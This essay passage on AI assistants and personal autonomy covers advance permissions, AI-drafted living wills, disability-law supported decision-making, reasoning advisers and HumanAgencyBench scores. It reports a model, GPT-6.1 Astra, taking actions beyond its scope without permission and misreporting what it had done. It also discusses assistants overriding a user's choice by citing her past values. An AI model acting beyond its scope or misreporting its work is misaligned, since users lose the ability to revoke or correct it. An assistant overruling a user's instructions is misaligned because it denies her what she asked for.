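This kind of permission answers the charge of paternalism more directly than asking does, because the assistant is following Ana's instruction rather than substituting a guess for it. Its protection depends on the agent staying within the permission's scope, which current agents don't always do. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after internal tests in which the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes failed to report accurately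 what it had done. Inaccurate reporting makes unauthorized action much worse, because Ana can't revoke permission for something she doesn't know about.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up whenever it meets an obstacle, in an interview quoted in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness but got worse at keeping to its scope. The reports give no failure rates, so they don't show how common the problem was, but they are still a good reason to enforce limits outside the model. If the assistant's account can't send mail to anyone Ana hasn't approved, that limit holds even when the model tries to go beyond its scope to finish a task.

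Even an obedient agent will meet cases that nobody foresaw. One model for this is broad consent in medical research, in which a donor lets researchers use her stored tissue for studies that no one has designed yet. She agrees to a kind of use and a way of supervising it. Typically an ethics committee reviews each new study, and she can withdraw. This is reasonable partly because the studies rarely affect her own life.

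Neither condition holds when an assistant treats "answer my work messages" as permission to accept a job in another city. Nobody reviews the new use, and the job would affect almost everything Ana does. So broad permission can plausibly cover an unforeseen meeting, but the assistant should return an unforeseen choice to her if its consequences are much larger than those of anything she had in mind. The assistant would have to predict what she had in mind, but that is easier than predicting whether she would move.

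### A living will that a model helps to write

Advance permission is most useful to someone who may later be unable to answer. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, accept Annoni's criticism that the P4 relies on presumed preferences. They use the term "AI paternalism" for handing the decision to a predictor completely and without checks. They propose that a person formally consent to the P4 while she still has capacity, then check that the living will it supports fits her values. Earp and colleagues welcome this proposal and a similar one from Ballantyne and Style, in which the P4 fills in an advance directive and the person approves or edits it, with her family if she wishes.

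This could produce two kinds of document. In the first, the P4 drafts the sentence "I would not want long-term ventilation after a severe stroke," and Ana reads and signs it. The sentence is then her own instruction, and her doctors no longer need the model. In the second, Ana signs a statement that doctors may consult the P4 about situations the document doesn't mention. This covers far more situations, but she approves a method without having seen the answer it will give about her.

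Both would meet much of Annoni's objection, because the person has done something to authorise what follows. The first is clearly stronger. The second resembles naming her sister as a proxy, which she can reasonably do without knowing every decision her sister will make. But she has known her sister for decades and has some idea how her sister thinks.

The draft could also lead Ana to agree with things she didn't believe before, as the agent's reasons did with some participants in the Singapore study. As a simple precaution, Ana could write her own answers before she sees the model's, and then discuss only the differences. She should also review the document every few years, or after a serious illness.

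Some critics would rather use AI only to help people write advance directives. Marchegiani, who proposed a tool to retrieve patients' own statements, still regards directives as the gold standard. She cites Battisti, who wants AI to help people write them instead of predicting the wishes of those who haven't, and Mertes, who thinks that gathering enough data to improve the P4 would burden people more than encouraging them to write a directive. They are probably right about anyone who can be persuaded to write one. Most people haven't written one, so hospitals will still need some way to decide for them.

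A directive also binds a later self who may disagree. The best-known case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He thought her doctors should follow it, because people have an interest in how their lives go as a whole, and the earlier Margo was the one able to judge that. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo now enjoys her life and no longer has the concerns that led her to sign.

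Ana faces a milder version if she tells her assistant, "Never let me take a job away from my mother, whatever I say later." If the assistant obeys, she can't revoke the instruction, and if she can revoke it, it doesn't bind her. Self-binding is easiest to defend when a person can name in advance a temporary state in which she expects to choose badly, as with software that blocks messages after a night out. Changing her mind about a job isn't such a state. A delay would be a better compromise, so that her new instruction takes effect after a week unless she withdraws it. (The company that wants an answer tonight makes even that costly.)

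### Supporting the person's own choice

Disability law starts from the different idea that a person who struggles to decide may need help deciding more than she needs someone to decide for her. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, says that disabled people have legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises, on an equal basis with others. It also requires states to give people the support they may need to use that capacity.

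Suppose Ana has dementia and her doctors think she should move into a care home. Her supporters might explain the options in the morning, when she follows conversation best, show her photographs of the rooms, take her to visit, and ask again the next day. An AI could do some of this well, such as putting a letter into plainer words or reminding her what she said after the visit. But Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and an assistant whose maker earns commission from care homes would not meet that requirement, however clearly it explained the options.

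In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty interprets Article 12 and says states should replace systems in which an appointed guardian decides by an adult's supposed best interests. If nobody can determine what she wants even after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. This is close to substituted judgment, but it gives more weight to what she can still express and requires others to try to find out what she wants first. A hospital that followed it couldn't use the time needed to wake a sedated patient as a reason to consult a P4 instead. The defence of the P4 against Annoni lacked this rule. If those efforts failed, the P4's output could be one piece of evidence for the interpretation.

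Critics reply that if Ana can't communicate and her sister interprets her wishes, her sister is making the decision, and calling it support may make it harder to hold the sister to account. If Ana has never been able to communicate any wishes, there may be almost nothing to interpret, and the people around her will probably go by what seems good for her and describe it as her will.

A person's "will and preferences" can also conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will, meaning her settled and deeply held commitments, from the preferences she expresses in the moment. A man who has always wanted to live may refuse food during a psychotic episode because he believes it is poisoned. Respecting his will means overriding his refusal, which might otherwise kill him. Szmukler would usually favour the will. That seems right in this case, but the same reasoning let an assistant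 decline Ana's job by citing what she used to say.

Australia and Canada have also resisted the committee's reading, declaring that they understand the convention to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances. The committee's strongest point is that guardians and doctors have often used "best interests" to ignore people who could have taken part. Its standard makes them look for the person's own view first, but somebody still has to decide when they can't find one.

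### An adviser that argues back

Someone with full capacity may still want help thinking. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes a personalised adviser that reasons with its user and leaves the decision to her. It would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and give advice that brings her closer to the second. If a guest who hopes to become a strict vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat her host has cooked, the adviser would take that hope into account in its answer.

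Then she says that she doesn't recognise herself in its answer. Lang sees three possible explanations:

- the models were wrong about her from the start;
- they were right, but her values have since changed;
- they are still right, and she is denying it because living up to her values is hard or because she doesn't know herself well.

When a person disowns a value that an AI adviser has attributed to her, the adviser may hold her to values she has outgrown if it sticks to its old model, or help her make excuses if it accepts whatever she says. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can learn something from whether she says she "never" held the value or "no longer" holds it, but only if she is honest and knows herself fairly well.

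To recognise excuses, Lang borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between two sorts of conflict. In the first, a visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but loving one doesn't count against loving the other. In the second, the aspiring vegetarian is drawn to the pleasure of eating meat, which shouldn't count at all from the point of view she endorses. On Callard's account, weakness of will arises only in the second sort. Ana's love of teaching and her wish to stay near her mother compete for her time but don't contradict each other. So if she now leans towards the job, Lang's adviser would have little reason to treat that as a lapse.

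In the deeper conflicts, the adviser would normally side with the values the person has thought about and endorsed, but not always, because a new inclination can be the beginning of a better value. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong, and readers think his impulse is better than his principles.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the person both give reasons. The adviser might ask Ana what has changed since she said she would never leave. An abrupt change would need more explanation than a small one, and if the answer stayed unclear, the adviser would leave its models unchanged until it learned more. It could challenge her decision but not veto it. Lang is replying partly to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who objects that a personalised model tries to predict what the person has to decide. Lang accepts this objection to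 an adviser that dictates answers, but thinks it doesn't apply to one that only joins the discussion.

That is a fair reply for an adviser that only advises, but Ana's assistant also sends emails. If it doesn't update its model because she hasn't explained herself well enough, and then acts on the old model, she has to justify herself to her software before it does what she wants. Her instruction should therefore take effect at once, even if the assistant still treats her explanation for it as doubtful. Lang's standard also favours articulate people. He leaves open how to design an adviser for users who have little self-insight or can't sustain a long discussion, and the choice blindness experiments show that people can fluently give reasons they have invented.

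Lang admits that people may defer to such an adviser and come to fit its description of them. He suggests making its style cautious by default and letting users choose a more forceful one, but he has no experimental evidence that users would keep their independence.

Ana could dispute the AI's model of her values more easily if she could see it. In the "value-stewardship agents" that Edelman and colleagues propose, the user could inspect the model, and each entry would describe what she pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice. If she says she wants to live healthily, the agent would ask what she cares about in living that way, and might record energy and pleasure in moving about instead of setting out to improve her blood tests. It would also check that a plan for this month's goals didn't undermine her other values.

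For Ana's job, an entry might read: "Ana looks for work where she can watch someone get better at something. This comes from a message she sent her sister in February, and she confirmed it in March." She could correct the entry, delete it, or ask which of the assistant's suggestions had relied on it. An unexplained score for "teaching" would be much harder for her to dispute.

Edelman and colleagues also offer a way to tell growth from drift. A new value may improve on an old one if it corrects an error or omission, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, might settle on respect for the person she is talking to. Ana might move from "stay in Mum's city" to "make sure Mum isn't lonely", which explains why living nearby mattered and what else might meet the same need. This test is more useful to an adviser than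 counting how often Ana has said each thing. It doesn't settle every case, because an assistant biased towards the move could suggest the same revision. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

### How far assistants support people's choices

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, a person's capacity to shape her future through her actions. For each behaviour, they had GPT-4.1 write messages from imaginary users and kept 500. Another model, o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

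| Behaviour | What the test looks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual value instead of steering the user away from it | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
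| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

The models' scores varied widely around the averages. Twelve of the older models scored under 10 per cent for asking questions, while four of the newest scored between 62 and 81 per cent. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67 per cent, but almost any added instruction, even a word limit, lowered its score. A company could therefore lose the behaviour by accident when it writes its own instructions for the model.

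Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for keeping social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24. A developer's models could also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Anthropic's models did best at leaving important decisions to the user, averaging 59.5 per cent, and worst at avoiding value manipulation, averaging 25.1. xAI's models showed nearly the reverse, averaging 17.8 per cent on the first and 52.0 on the second. So one assistant might leave the decision about the job to Ana but talk her out of an eccentric reason for refusing it, while another might accept her reason but make the decision for her.

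The marking is reasonably consistent with human judgment. When 468 people judged 900 of the replies, o3 agreed with their average better than individual people agreed with the average of the others. But the test used single English messages from invented users, and even the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025. It also measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show what they would do with access to somebody's email. The later trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra concerned actions, so a model could have that fault and still score well on this test.

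Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets, and the test of important decisions shows why. In each message, the user asks the model to decide, says she will act on its answer, and gives a reason such as stress. Models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway. A model loses points for making a recommendation even though the user asked for one, and Sunstein would say that forcing her to choose can be paternalistic too. If Ana has thought about the job for a week and wants someone else to break the tie, an assistant that keeps telling her to decide for herself is overruling her instruction.
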